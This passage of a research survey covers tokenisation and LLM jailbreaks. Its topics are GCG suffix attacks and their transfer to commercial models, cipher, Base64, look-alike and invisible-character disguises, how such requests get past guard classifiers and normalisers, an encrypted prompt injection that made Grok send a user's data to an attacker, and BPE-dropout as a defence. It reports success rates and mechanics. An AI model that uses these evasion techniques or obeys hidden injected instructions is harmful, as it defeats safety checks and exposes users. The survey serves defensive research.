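*AdversariaLLM* tested 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs and found that the filter discards more than half of them. Its check, which encodes the whole conversation, rejected 56.4%, while the older check in nanoGCG, which covers only the suffix, rejected 54.7%. About one in 27 of the candidates that passed the older check was impossible to type, and in some cases the share reached 15%.

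The better filter, together with fixes to spaces and end-of-turn tokens, raised the measured attack success rate by up to 28%. Faulty tokenisation code can therefore make a model look safer than it is. It can also make a model look less safe than it is, by counting suffixes that work only as token IDs as successful attacks.

Many programs also limit the search to tokens made of ASCII characters (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation). Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, say that this reduces the number of sequences that fail the round trip. This is probably because the limit excludes tokens that hold only part of a multi-byte character.

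Hayase and colleagues re-encoded each candidate suffix and scored the tokens the model would receive. They noticed no effect on the attack's success. Re-encoding rules out many token sequences, but enough remain for the search to find good ones. A suffix's dependence on exact tokens may matter more when the service encodes text unpredictably, as with BPE-dropout.

### Which tokens the search uses

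Geiping and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B with various parts of the model's vocabulary. They also used GCG for other goals, such as making the model repeat its confidential system message, or making a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund against its instructions. They measured success by how much of the intended text appeared in the reply, averaged over 50 replies. The table gives results for individual suffixes.

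| Tokens allowed | Number of tokens | Repeats system message | Promises refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 69.1% and 72.9% | 90.5% to 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82.3% | – |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80.2% | 9.8% |
| Chinese | 700 | 63.3% | – |

Shrinking the vocabulary didn't reliably weaken the attack, evidently because which tokens were available mattered more than how many. With 1,582 symbols and punctuation marks, the search did slightly better at extracting the system message than with 25,420 ASCII tokens, but it almost failed to get a refund. Extraction got worse when Geiping and colleagues removed from the ASCII set about 1,400 tokens associated with programming, such as brackets and certain keywords, even though 24,021 tokens remained.

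The contents of the suffixes may explain why. Suffixes for Llama 2 often contained brackets and fragments of code, which seem to make the model treat the prompt as a program to complete. They also often contained a piece of the marker that separates turns in Llama 2's chat template. This piece is an ordinary token, and it resembles the stand-ins for control tokens that Zhu and colleagues later looked for deliberately.

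Some glitch tokens also kept appearing, including "Mediabestanden", the Dutch word that Llama 2 returned as "hello world" when asked to repeat it. Geiping and colleagues weren't looking for glitch tokens when they ran the search. They blame these tokens on poor oversight of how the vocabulary was built and recommend auditing it. However, they didn't repeat the search without these tokens, so their experiment shows that glitch tokens occur in successful suffixes but not whether the attacks would work without them.

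GCG's formula also gives a reason to doubt that the most neglected entries are the most useful. If an entry's embedding is close to zero, so is its product with the gradient, and GCG is unlikely to shortlist it. The glitch tokens in the suffixes are therefore probably ones that the model has learned something about and whose embeddings are not close to zero. Geiping and colleagues didn't measure this.

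### Suffixes that work on other models

An attacker can prepare a suffix on an open model and use it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two model families derived from Llama, and tested the suffixes on 388 requests to commercial models. They counted a request as a success if at least one suffix worked.

| Target | Plain request | Best of several suffixes |
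|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues point out that suffixes transferred even to models that represent the same text with completely different tokens, so transfer does not require a shared tokeniser. They suggest that the suffixes may have transferred so often to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

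A shared tokeniser also does not guarantee that suffixes transfer between models. *Snare* (2026) trained small sets of extra weights to protect three models against suffix searches, which leaves the vocabulary unchanged. Suffixes optimised on the original models never worked on the protected versions. Hayase and colleagues tried to make models produce exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting a compliant reply. Prompts optimised on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna never succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter version.

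The tokeniser affects which models an attacker can easily combine. Zou and colleagues added up the gradients from several models, which is simple only if the models share a vocabulary, because each gradient has one number per vocabulary entry. *InjecMEM* (2026) handles models with different vocabularies by storing the suffix as text and translating each model's gradient into a single vocabulary.

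*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which searches for suffixes without using gradients. It swaps tokens at random, decodes each candidate to text, and encodes that text with each source model's own tokeniser. It then adds up the models' losses, giving more weight to models the suffix hasn't yet jailbroken. When the search ends, RAILS picks 100 varied candidates from all those it has tried, keeps the ones that produce harmful replies on the source models, and tries up to 20 of them on the target.

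RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 92.7% to Llama 3 8B, compared with published rates of 43.9% and 9.0% for GCG. The comparison is skewed towards RAILS because it gets up to 20 attempts. With equal compute and one attempt each, its basic search scored 42% on Llama 2 and GCG scored 45%. A stricter loss and a better choice of the final suffix raised RAILS to 78%, still with one attempt. The search itself was no better than GCG's, so most of the improvement came from checking which suffixes produced harmful replies.

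### Does similar tokenisation explain transfer?

Nurlanov and colleagues argue that optimising across different tokenisers is the main reason their suffixes transfer. They first compare vocabularies by asking what share of one model's entries also exist in another's:

|V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁|

Llama 2 shares 60% of its vocabulary with Qwen, but Qwen shares only 11% of its vocabulary with Llama 2, because Qwen's vocabulary is almost five times as large. The two percentages should imply the same number of shared entries, but they give about 19,200 and 16,700, possibly because several Llama 2 entries count as the same string. The average over all pairs of six tokenisers is 49.0%.

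They then encode each finished suffix with all six tokenisers and calculate the share of tokens each pair has in common. The average overlap is 84.0% for suffixes optimised on several models and 81.1% for those optimised on one. They take the difference as a sign that searching across several models finds patterns that persist across tokenisers.

The difference is small and comes mostly from Baichuan 2. Without that model, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%. Baichuan 2 wasn't a target in the transfer tests, so its tokeniser can't explain why the suffixes worked on GPT and Gemini. Agreement between the Llama 2 and GPT-4 tokenisers averaged 82.5% for both kinds of suffix.

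The attack results don't show a clear effect of tokenisation either. The table gives success rates on older commercial models for suffixes from different combinations of source models.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2, Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
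| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Adding Vicuna, which uses Llama 2's tokeniser, to Llama 2 made little difference. Adding Qwen, which has a different tokeniser, helped noticeably on two of the three targets. This is the best evidence for the tokenisation theory, but Qwen also differs from Llama 2 in its training data and weights, whereas this version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

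Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in the last row increases the number of different tokenisers from two to three. The success rate rose on GPT-4 but fell on GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which implies 41 test requests, so successes on GPT-4 rose from five to nine.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokeniser, so they receive identical tokens for the same suffix. Suffixes optimised on Qwen alone worked on 70.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 9.8% to GPT-4. Something other than tokenisation must account for that gap, most likely the models' training. Similar segmentation is only weakly correlated with transfer between models.

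Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on what happens inside the model. They average a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result, v, is called the refusal direction, because adding it to the activations tends to make a model refuse and subtracting it tends to prevent refusal. If a prompt has activations a without the suffix and a′ with it, the suffix pushes the model away from refusal by

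a · v − a′ · v

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tried them on requests they weren't made for. On all four models, a stronger push went with higher odds of success, which rose by a factor of about 4 to 35 per standard deviation, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original mattered much less.

They also tested the idea by changing GCG's loss to reward this push. Success on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.38% to 2.14% with the best setting, but fell below the original rate when the setting was too strong. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but it comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence of a cause than Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison of tokens.

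The two explanations are compatible, since a tokeniser that splits a suffix differently could weaken its effect on the model. A direct test would compare how one model responds to the same suffix when it is split by the model's own tokeniser and when it is split as another tokeniser would split it, as far as the model's vocabulary allows, but neither group ran one.

### Would a different vocabulary protect a model?

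None of these experiments compared models that differ only in vocabulary size, so any claim about its effect is an inference. GCG did much worse on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, and Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large. But RAILS succeeded about equally often on both, which suggests that GCG was too weak a search to reveal Llama 3's vulnerability. Geh and colleagues' GCG scores for three models don't isolate the effect of vocabulary size either, because those models differ in much more than vocabulary.

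Using a much smaller vocabulary wouldn't meaningfully limit the search space, since even 48 tokens allow more than 10³³ suffixes of length 20. Geiping and colleagues found that the search worked poorly with sets of 48 and 64 tokens, but these sets consisted of invisible characters and accent marks, and no useful model could have a vocabulary limited to those.

A secret tokeniser would prevent an attacker from checking in advance how the target will split a suffix. It would also make glitch tokens and substitutes for control tokens harder to find. But Zou and colleagues optimised their suffixes entirely on other models and didn't use the commercial models' tokenisers, so secrecy wouldn't have prevented their results.

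An attacker who can query the target needs its tokeniser even less. Hayase and colleagues attacked an OpenAI content filter that accepts text and returns scores for several kinds of harm. They searched for a suffix that lowered the total score, without using a local copy of the filter or a similar model. After 2,000 requests they had a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the filter. Without any suffix, the filter had let through about a third of the full set. The procedure doesn't depend on knowing how the target splits text, though they didn't test it on a tokeniser that was secret by design.

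Restricting access to the model's output probabilities is likely to help more. Hayase and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce exact harmful strings, and succeeded on 79.6% of them for at most ten cents each. They used Mistral 7B, which has a different tokeniser, to guide their search, but they also needed probabilities from OpenAI's API. OpenAI later changed the API, and the researchers say the attack is now significantly more expensive but still possible.

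Removing rare tokens probably wouldn't stop suffix attacks, though it is sensible for other reasons. The suffixes made only of symbols or Chinese characters extracted the system message even though they can't contain "Mediabestanden" or similar glitch tokens. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that a single space at the end of the chat template could make open models answer harmful requests, and that many of the tokens with this effect are very common in training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) tested removing rare entries as a defence against a privacy attack and found that it can make the tokeniser less useful.

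A perplexity filter targets the gibberish as a whole by rejecting text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Nurlanov and colleagues set one strictly enough to block 5% of real users' prompts. GCG still succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 and RAILS on 38%, although neither method optimised its suffixes to look like normal text.

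## Jailbreaks that encode or disguise the request

A suffix attack leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a filter that checks only the request can still recognise it. Other jailbreaks disguise the request itself. The attacker writes it in a code, replaces letters with look-alikes or adds invisible characters, and relies on the model to work out the meaning. The attacker can do all of this through an ordinary text box.

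Suppose the toy tokeniser also has the 256 byte tokens, so it can encode any text. The table shows what happens to "lower", which is normally a single token.

| Disguise | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | lower | lower |
| Cipher that swaps l with t and e with h | towhr | t, o, w, h, r |
| Base64 | bG93ZXI= | eight single characters |
| Cyrillic letter in place of the o | lоwer | l, two bytes, w, er |
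| Invisible character after the o | lower | lo, four bytes, w, er |

Every disguise removes the token "lower", but some are much harder to read than others. To read a cipher, the model has to convert each letter back and reassemble the word. Base64, a standard way of writing any data in printable characters, turns every three bytes into four characters, so the encoded form of a word depends on its position. With a space in front, for example, "lower" becomes IGxvd2Vy. Look-alikes and invisible characters are easier to read, because the model only has to treat a Cyrillic letter as the Latin letter it resembles, much as it would correct a typing error, and it can ignore an invisible character.

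### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that Base64 jailbreaks work because a model can learn to read Base64 in pre-training without learning to refuse a request written in it. They called this mismatched generalisation, and researchers still use the explanation. Geh and colleagues' conjecture about unusual segmentations applies the same idea to tokens.

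*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested Base64 jailbreaks on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, then leading models. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, but doing both worked best by far. This suggests that a model which starts to answer in plain text can still recognise what it is writing and stop. The paper's attacks, some of which used no encoding, got on-topic answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests. The paper didn't rate how accurate or useful the answers were.

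Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also predicted that scaling wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse, because larger models would learn more abilities that safety training misses. Tests on newer models partly support this. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) tried letter-swapping ciphers on commercial models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 replied with gibberish. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash could use the cipher, and they complied with a harmful request in all five tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in four of five but gave little detail. GPT-5.5 complied in one of five, but in all five when the cipher was combined with a known jailbreak. These are small samples from very few requests.

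The difficulty of the cipher also mattered. The models refused when it changed only a few letters, presumably because they could still recognise the harmful words. They complied once it changed enough letters, though the threshold differed between models. A cipher therefore has to disguise the request enough to avoid a refusal while keeping it readable to the model, and more capable models can read harder ciphers.

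Rivasseau turned off the models' written reasoning for these tests. With reasoning on, the models decoded the request into plain English, and the cipher no longer stopped them from refusing. This fits the tokenisation account, because decoding puts the request back into the ordinary tokens that safety training used. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a customer tries to turn reasoning off. However, reasoning made Qwen3 more likely to obey a forged turn in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

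A different test of the theory is less informative because it covered only seven categories of harm and none of its framings used an encoding. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined several ways of framing a request, which raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% (one category) to 71.4% (five).

### How much of the effect comes from tokens

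A cipher changes both the characters and the tokens, so a successful cipher attack doesn't show which change mattered. AdvTok changes only the tokens and shows that this alone can weaken refusal. It is harder to establish whether token changes explain much of the success of ciphers.

Tokenisers split enciphered text into more tokens than the same text in plain English. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) reports that a 613-character passage took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and 294 after every letter was shifted three places along the alphabet. The average token shrank from 4.8 characters to 2.1. The pattern was the same with the tokenisers of Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, whose vocabularies range from about 128,000 to 262,000 entries. A larger vocabulary doesn't prevent the fragmentation, because it still consists of strings that are common in ordinary text.

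The number of tokens in an encoded text is a poor guide to whether a model can read it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured how much various encodings increase a text's token count in GPT-4's tokeniser.

| Encoding | Tokens compared with plain text |
|---|---|
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 2.44 times |
| Caesar (shifted alphabet) | 2.48 times |
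| AES (strong encryption) | 4.77 times |
| Morse code | 6.9 times |

Capable models read simple Morse code well despite its length, probably because they saw a lot of it in training. No model can read AES text directly, even though it uses fewer tokens than Morse. The Atbash and Caesar ciphers fragment text almost equally, but Caesar is more common in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, especially on Atbash. OpenAI used the same vocabulary for both models, so tokenisation can't explain that difference.

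*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless science questions and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual score on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. In a sample of transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku failed to decode, and accuracy was closely related to successful decoding.

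Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.59 among the ciphers. Fragmentation may contribute, but longer prompts often also have more complicated encodings and more instructions. None of these experiments tested the same encoded request on two models that differ only in their tokeniser. The evidence so far suggests that fragmentation makes decoding harder, but that a model's familiarity with the encoding and its reasoning ability have more effect on whether it succeeds.

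Tokenisation also affects the reply. The models in Rivasseau's tests often misspelled words when replying in the cipher, which he attributes to their tokenisers and to how rarely they write in single letters. Such mistakes matter little in prose but could break a computer program.

Fragmentation can also make the attack detectable. Zychlinski and Kainan flag a prompt if its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, such as 2.92 for GPT-4o. Their method was at least 99.1% accurate with every tokeniser and encoding on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, though they chose the thresholds on the same data. The check adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

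The filter works poorly on Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore use GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise non-Latin scripts before applying the threshold. They don't test encoded versions of Chinese or Arabic, so an attacker might use one of those languages to avoid the filter. Changing just a few letters could also leave the average number of characters per token above the threshold.

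### Look-alike letters

A Cyrillic "о" and a Latin "o" look the same, but Unicode, the standard that numbers every character, gives them different numbers. Small classifiers can be very sensitive to the difference, as they are to the letters TokenBreak adds. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alikes on RoBERTa, a small model trained to detect AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing more didn't increase that share. This detector doesn't screen for harmful requests, but many guard models also depend on familiar tokens.

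Large models usually handle look-alike characters better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models recognise most of them, with exceptions such as one version of the digit 7.

Unicode also contains whole alphabets in decorative styles, such as mathematical bold (𝐥𝐨𝐰𝐞𝐫). Each of these letters takes four bytes, so a tokeniser that can only encode them one byte at a time would split this word into 20 tokens. *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension* (2024) tested 15 models on 38 character sets and counted misunderstandings separately from jailbreaks.

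| Model | Jailbreaks | Hallucinations | Comprehension errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 2 | 1 |

Llama 2 had the fewest successful jailbreaks, but it usually couldn't read the text. Claude 3 Opus read nearly all of it and complied. These models are old, and later safety training may have covered these styles, but the table shows that a low jailbreak success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model recognised and refused the request.

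### Characters that nobody sees

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape of their own. Variation selectors, for example, choose between versions of the preceding character, such as a plain or a coloured check mark. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but the tokeniser still encodes them. Of the 256 selectors, 240 take four bytes each. Llama 2 uses a token for each of those bytes, while Llama 3.1 generally uses three tokens per selector.

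Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, added invisible variation selectors after a request. The request's own words keep their usual tokens, so the selectors act as an invisible adversarial suffix. Like GCG, their program searches for a suffix that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, but it does so by randomly changing a few selectors at a time. It then tries successful suffixes on requests that are still failing. They tested 50 requests, allowed repeated tries and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top harmfulness score.

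| Model | No suffix | Random invisible suffix | Optimised invisible suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 12% | 28% | 100% |

Random selectors were far less effective than optimised ones, so most of the effect comes from the search. The suffixes contained 800 selectors (1,200 for Llama 3.1), or roughly 3,000 tokens or more. A person wouldn't notice them, but a program could easily detect them by comparing the prompt's visible length with its token count.

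Invisible characters can also spell out a message. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid harmless instructions in trivia questions and checked whether models gave the hidden answer instead of the correct one. One encoding writes each letter as eight invisible characters that stand for zeros and ones. The other uses Unicode Tags, a set of invisible characters with one for each letter. "Reply VIOLET" therefore becomes 96 characters with the first encoding and 12 with the second.

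A tool for running Python code made the biggest difference. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 16.9% of the hidden instructions without the tool and 71.2% with it, and GPT-5.2 went from 0.1% to 20.6%. But most successes came when the prompt also explained that hidden text was present or how to decode it. Without the tool or any explanation, no model followed more than 1.1%, and with the tool alone, models followed between 0% and 11%. Someone who controls only a web page could include an explanation in visible text, but would then lose the benefit of hiding the message.

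The models also differed in which characters they could decode. With the tool and an explanation, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages written as zeros and ones but almost none of those in Tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed every message in Tags. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenisers may represent these characters differently, but didn't examine the tokenisers.

### Cleaning up the text first

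A service can undo some disguises by applying a standard Unicode normalisation form before a guard or model receives the text. *Data interference* (2025) explains that these forms are based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence covers characters that share a meaning but may look different. The NFKC form applies both and would turn 𝐥𝐨𝐰𝐞𝐫 into "lower", which then becomes a single token again.

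NFKC doesn't change a Cyrillic "о" into a Latin "o", because they are letters of different alphabets. Converting one to the other requires a separate table of look-alikes. Applying that table to every word would corrupt ordinary Russian, but a service could apply it only to words that mix alphabets. NFKC also leaves variation selectors in place, so the service has to delete invisible characters separately.

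Each of these steps can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. Ignoring case merges names that many programming languages treat as different, and collapsing spaces destroys the indentation that Python relies on. Graves warns that deleting all zero-width characters would break some Indian scripts and emoji built from several parts. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) notes that variation selectors distinguish versions of the same character in Chinese and Japanese.

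There is no fixed list of invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a document and a spreadsheet file, but some of these may be visible in other software.

A service could avoid damaging the user's text by cleaning only the guard's copy and sending the original to the main model. This is risky if the invisible characters carry a message, because the guard would receive only the harmless text while the main model also received the hidden instruction. It is safer to check both copies, or to remove the suspicious characters from the main model's copy too and accept some damage.

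### Passing the guard and getting an answer

Normalisation works only if it turns many disguised versions into the same text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Depth, Not Breadth* against Best-of-N, an attack that randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters until one version succeeds. Their normaliser applied NFKC, ignored capitals and collapsed spaces, but 100 versions of a request remained 100 different texts. The normaliser can turn "LoWeR" back into "lower", but it can't repair "lwoer", and a single scrambled word is enough to make two versions different.

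They compared this character search with a code encoding, which presents the request as part of a program for the model to complete. Both attacks had 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The code prompt for a given request stayed the same across tries, so only the randomness of the model's replies could change the outcome. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with each of two guard set-ups.

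| | Character search | Code encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that succeeded with no guard | 89 | 95 |
| **Normaliser and WildGuard** | | |
| Requests that passed the guard at least once | 93 | 60 |
| Requests that then succeeded | 78 | 58 |
| Share of unguarded successes kept | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| **LlamaGuard 3 without a normaliser** | | |
| Requests that passed the guard at least once | 53 | 14 |
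| Requests that then succeeded | 16 | 13 |
| Share of unguarded successes kept | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The character search passed both guards much more often than the code encoding did. LlamaGuard 3 let through 53 requests from the character search and 14 from the code encoding, but only 16 of the 53 succeeded, compared with 13 of the 14. The difference between 16 and 13 successes is not statistically significant.

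The two stages need separate counts because a different program determines each. WildGuard let through the same 93 character-search requests and 60 code requests when Zhang and colleagues changed the main model to Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2, because it checks only the prompt. The share of admitted character-search requests that succeeded fell from 84% with Llama to 68% with Qwen and 37% with Gemma. On Gemma, the code encoding therefore kept 0.61 of its unguarded successes, compared with 0.55 for the character search. The guard let through far more of the character-search requests, but those two figures alone could be misread as showing that it was worse at stopping code.

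The number of versions of a request that pass also matters, because each one is another chance to succeed. WildGuard let through about 45% of the character-search prompts, often dozens for each admitted request. LlamaGuard 3 let through 2.6%, often only one for each admitted request.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also measured how often jailbreaks got past classifiers separately from how much they reduced the models' accuracy. On 25 harmful biology prompts, complex ciphers got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy on the harmless questions by about a third. Most other jailbreaks in the collection rarely got past the classifiers. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds a prefix optimised against the classifiers and leaves the question in plain text, got past them 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, so an attacker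 who can find such a prefix has little reason to use a cipher.

Another experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* suggests that broken-up words aren't necessary either. Paraphrases in normal spelling defeated LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3.1 together on 52 requests, compared with 16 for the character search. Varying the wording inside the code encoding raised its successes from 13 to 57. LlamaGuard 3 seems to have trouble with many different versions of a request.

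The code encoding itself was more effective against SAGE, a defence that asks the main model to judge the request before answering. With one fixed prompt per request, successes rose from 7 in plain text to 67 in code, although only 24 requests produced replies with practically useful detail. SAGE makes a new judgement on every try, so an attacker who repeats a request can eventually get it approved. In a separate run with the model's randomness turned off, successes under SAGE fell from 59 to 16, while those against the undefended model fell only from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check that always gives the same verdict for the same text.

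### Decoding before the check

A service can decode suspicious strings in Base64 and other common encodings and give the results to the guard. However, it will also decode harmless images, identifiers and pieces of code that use the same format, and attackers can apply several encodings in a row. The service cannot try every letter substitution, because the English alphabet can be rearranged in 26 × 25 × … × 1 ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶.

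Rivasseau proposes a classifier that detects attempts to communicate in code, whatever the content. It could send the message for further checks rather than ban the user, since people also use ciphers for puzzles and teaching. Requiring the model to reason helps it refuse but doesn't help a guard that only checks the encoded prompt and reply. A guard that can read the reasoning could check the decoded request there, though Rivasseau didn't test this.

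Attackers can also hide instructions with strong encryption. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack called Cryptographic Context Injection, in which the prompt or a web page contains AES-encrypted text, the key and a request to decrypt the text. The model can't decrypt it by itself, so it runs a decryption program with its code tool. The tool outputs the attacker's instructions in plain text, and the model tends to trust tool output more than text from a web page.

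The guard that checked the original page had no readable text to judge. A different tokeniser wouldn't help, because the message is unreadable until a program decrypts it. The key is on the page, so the guard could in principle decrypt the message itself, but it would then need to run code that an attacker had influenced.

In a demonstration on xAI's Grok, a user asked for a summary of a web page, and the model sent the user's name, approximate location and chat history to the attacker's server without asking for confirmation. Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on August 19. On Google's Gemini, a similar prompt produced instructions for an incendiary weapon. The model encrypted them again before replying, so a filter on the final answer could not have detected them either. The attack's success on Gemini had dropped sharply by August, for reasons that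 aren't clear. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, gives no success rates, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

A service can still check the text after decryption, when the tool's output is in ordinary words and tokens. Adversa AI puts more weight on limiting what the agent can do. It recommends processing untrusted pages in a separate context without tools or passwords, and requiring confirmation before the agent contacts a new server. These limits would apply equally to instructions in Base64, invisible characters or plain English, because they don't depend on whether a guard can read the attacker's message.

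## Randomising tokenisation when the model is used

A suffix search depends on the tokeniser splitting the same text the same way every time, so that an attacker who tests a suffix on their own copy of a model knows which tokens the service's copy will receive. A service can make the tokens unpredictable by splitting each message at random before the model reads it, which researchers call re-tokenisation. This needs no second model or retraining, and it doesn't change the text.

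### Skipping merges

The usual tool is BPE-dropout, which *BPE-Dropout* introduced for training translation models. The tokeniser starts from single characters and lists every merge it could make next. It deletes each merge from the list with probability p, applies the highest-ranking one left, and then lists the possible merges again. It stops when the list is empty, either because no merge applies or because it has deleted them all. If the same merge could apply in two places in a word, the tokeniser keeps or deletes each one separately. With p = 0 this is standard BPE, and with p = 1 every word stays split into single characters.

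For "lower", the first list of merges in the toy tokeniser contains l + o and e + r. At p = 0.4, the tokeniser keeps l + o 60% of the time and applies it, because it ranks above e + r. It deletes l + o but keeps and applies e + r 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). The remaining 16% of the time, it deletes both and leaves five letters. A deleted merge can return in the next list, so l + o can still be applied after e + r.

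The word ends up as one token only if all four merges happen, which they can do in three orders. The standard order has probability (1 − p)⁴. In the other two, e + r happens early because the tokeniser deleted a higher-ranking merge, and each has probability p(1 − p)⁴. The total is

(1 − p)⁴(1 + 2p)

or about 23% at p = 0.4. The same bookkeeping gives the probability of every segmentation.

| Segmentation | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
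|---|---|---|
| lower | 78.7% | 23.3% |
| low, er | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| low, e, r | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| lo, w, er | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| lo, w, e, r | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| l, o, w, er | 0.9% | 9.6% |
| l, o, w, e, r | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| **Average number of tokens** | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Tokens that take more merges to build break more often. At a dropout rate of p = 0.4, "er" on its own stays whole 60% of the time. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* points out that the dropout rate controls the number of splits only indirectly, because that number also depends on the text and the tokeniser's merges.

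GCG measures how well a suffix works for one particular sequence of embeddings, and dropout gives the model a different sequence. If each token in a 20-token suffix took a single merge to build, all twenty would survive dropout at p = 0.4 with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. Dropout should disrupt an ordinary question less, because models usually understand text in non-canonical tokens, and the defence relies on this difference.

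### The first test

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested re-tokenisation as a defence against GCG. They optimised suffixes on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B together, without dropout, and also tested them on Falcon 7B, which has a different vocabulary. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and averaged four runs because the splits are random. A rate of 0.4 lowered attack success the most on Vicuna and Guanaco.

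| Model | Dropout rate | Request with suffix | Plain request | Request with spaced characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0 | 79% | 6% | 7% |
| Vicuna | 0.4 | 52% | 11% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 0 | 95% | 31% | 77% |
| Guanaco | 0.4 | 52% | 33% | 50% |
| Falcon | 0 | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Falcon | 0.4 | 78% | 73% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues describe Falcon's rate as unchanged, although it rose from 70% to 78% in these figures. The result provides little evidence for or against the defence, because Falcon complied with 78% of plain requests, more than with the suffix added, so there was no working attack to disrupt.

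The defence also made some plain requests more successful. At a rate of 0.4, success rose by only five percentage points on Vicuna and two on Guanaco, though Vicuna's success rate almost doubled. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models are not good at refusing when the usual tokenisation is disrupted, the weakness that AdvTok later exploited.

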